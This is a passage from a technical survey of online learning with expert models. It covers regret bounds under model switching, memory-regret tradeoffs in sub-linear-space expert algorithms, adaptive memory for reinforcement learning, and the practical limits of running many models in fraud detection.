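Remembering past winners helps less when the learner chooses among finished models. Gafni and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Zheng and colleagues for a benchmark that switches s times but uses only M of the m models. Its regret is of order √(n((s + 1) log n + M log m)). The log m term is multiplied by M instead of the number of switches because the learner has to find each good model only once. With a million steps and 100 switches among four good models, this bound is about a fifth lower than the fixed-share bound if there are a million candidates, ignoring constants, and no lower if there are ten. The fixed-share bound depends on the number of candidates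 only through its logarithm, so remembering past winners can reduce it only a little.

CONDOR, a 2020 method, stores old models and weights them by their recent losses. Its guarantee over the whole run is of order V^(1/3) n^(2/3), the same as for restarts. CONDOR requires a known limit on V to set the update period.

*Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) studies how many old blocks are worth keeping when only part of the environment changes at a time. The learner controls a system over a series of deployments, and at most a fraction ε of the rewards and transition probabilities can change between one deployment and the next. The learner stores only counts and sums for each deployment. To estimate one quantity, it adds past deployments one by one, newest first, and stops when no single value lies in all the confidence intervals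 computed so far.

About 1/ε summaries are enough. With ε = 0.02, a typical quantity stays the same for about 50 deployments, so older records rarely still apply. Giving each quantity its own history reduced the loss by 28% compared with one shared history when ε was 0.02, and by 65% when ε was 0.005. These results come from simulations with independent samples, in which the learner knew both ε and the dates of the boundaries.

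### Keeping records for only some of the models

All the methods above store at least one number per model, which can take too much memory when the candidates are, for example, every combination of a long list of rules. Srinivas, Woodruff and colleagues (2022), in *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem*, prove that a learner whose average regret per step is at most ε needs memory of at least order m/(ε²n), even without drift.

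A rough argument explains the formula. Detecting that one model is better than the rest by ε takes about 1/ε² steps. A learner with room for r records can test r models at a time, so it can test about rε²n models in n steps, and this must be at least m to cover them all. With a million models and a million steps, an average regret of 0.05 requires about 400 records, ignoring constants. To reach the usual rate of 1/√n, which is 0.001 here, the learner needs a record for nearly every model.

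Reaching this limit on arbitrary sequences took three steps. Peng and Zhang (2022), in *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space*, keep a small pool of models, add a few random ones at the start of each block and restart exponential weights over the pool. They drop a model if an older one in the pool has done nearly as well since that model joined. Keeping only models with low average loss would not work, because a steadily good model could be replaced by newcomers that did better only briefly. With about √m records, the algorithm's regret grows like n^(4/5).

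In *Improved Space Bounds for Learning with Experts*, Aamand, Chen and colleagues (2023) compare each model's loss since its own arrival, which requires storing one total per model instead of one per pair. Combining this with blocks of several lengths lowers the growth to n^(2/3).

*Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) reaches √(mn/r), which matches the limit up to logarithmic factors. In the basic form of its rule, a model stays in the pool only if it beats the strategy of using the best other pool member in each block. Each remaining model's advantage has to be about twice the previous one's, so only about log n models can remain.

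That rule uses a changing benchmark to decide which models to drop, but the final guarantee is relative to the single best model for the whole run. This is true of all three methods, so none is guaranteed to follow a best model that changes. Braverman and colleagues explain that the layered pools do badly on short intervals.

Their own method closes this gap. At each step it follows one model and checks the loss of one other, and its memory grows only as a power of log n. On every interval of L steps, its regret is of order √(mL), up to logarithmic factors. Splitting the run into blocks, as before, gives a dynamic regret of order n^(2/3) (mV)^(1/3). This bound has m where the restart scheme's bound has log m, which makes it about five times larger for 1,000 models, before the extra logarithms. The increase comes from observing only two losses per step, and extra memory would not remove it.

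*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* proves that a learner that sees only the loss of the model it is using cannot guarantee regret of order L^(1−c) on every interval of length L, for any fixed c above zero. If it rarely tries the other models, it can't tell when one of them has improved.

Most operators are limited more by how many models they can run than by how many records they can store. Totals for a million models take eight megabytes, but scoring a million models on every payment would take a lot of computation, so a method that runs two per step is useful even when memory is plentiful. Its guarantee assumes that the data don't react to the learner's choices, but fraudsters do react. Against an opponent who sees past choices, Peng and Rubinstein prove that a learner needs about √m records to keep its average regret shrinking, even if it sees every model's loss.
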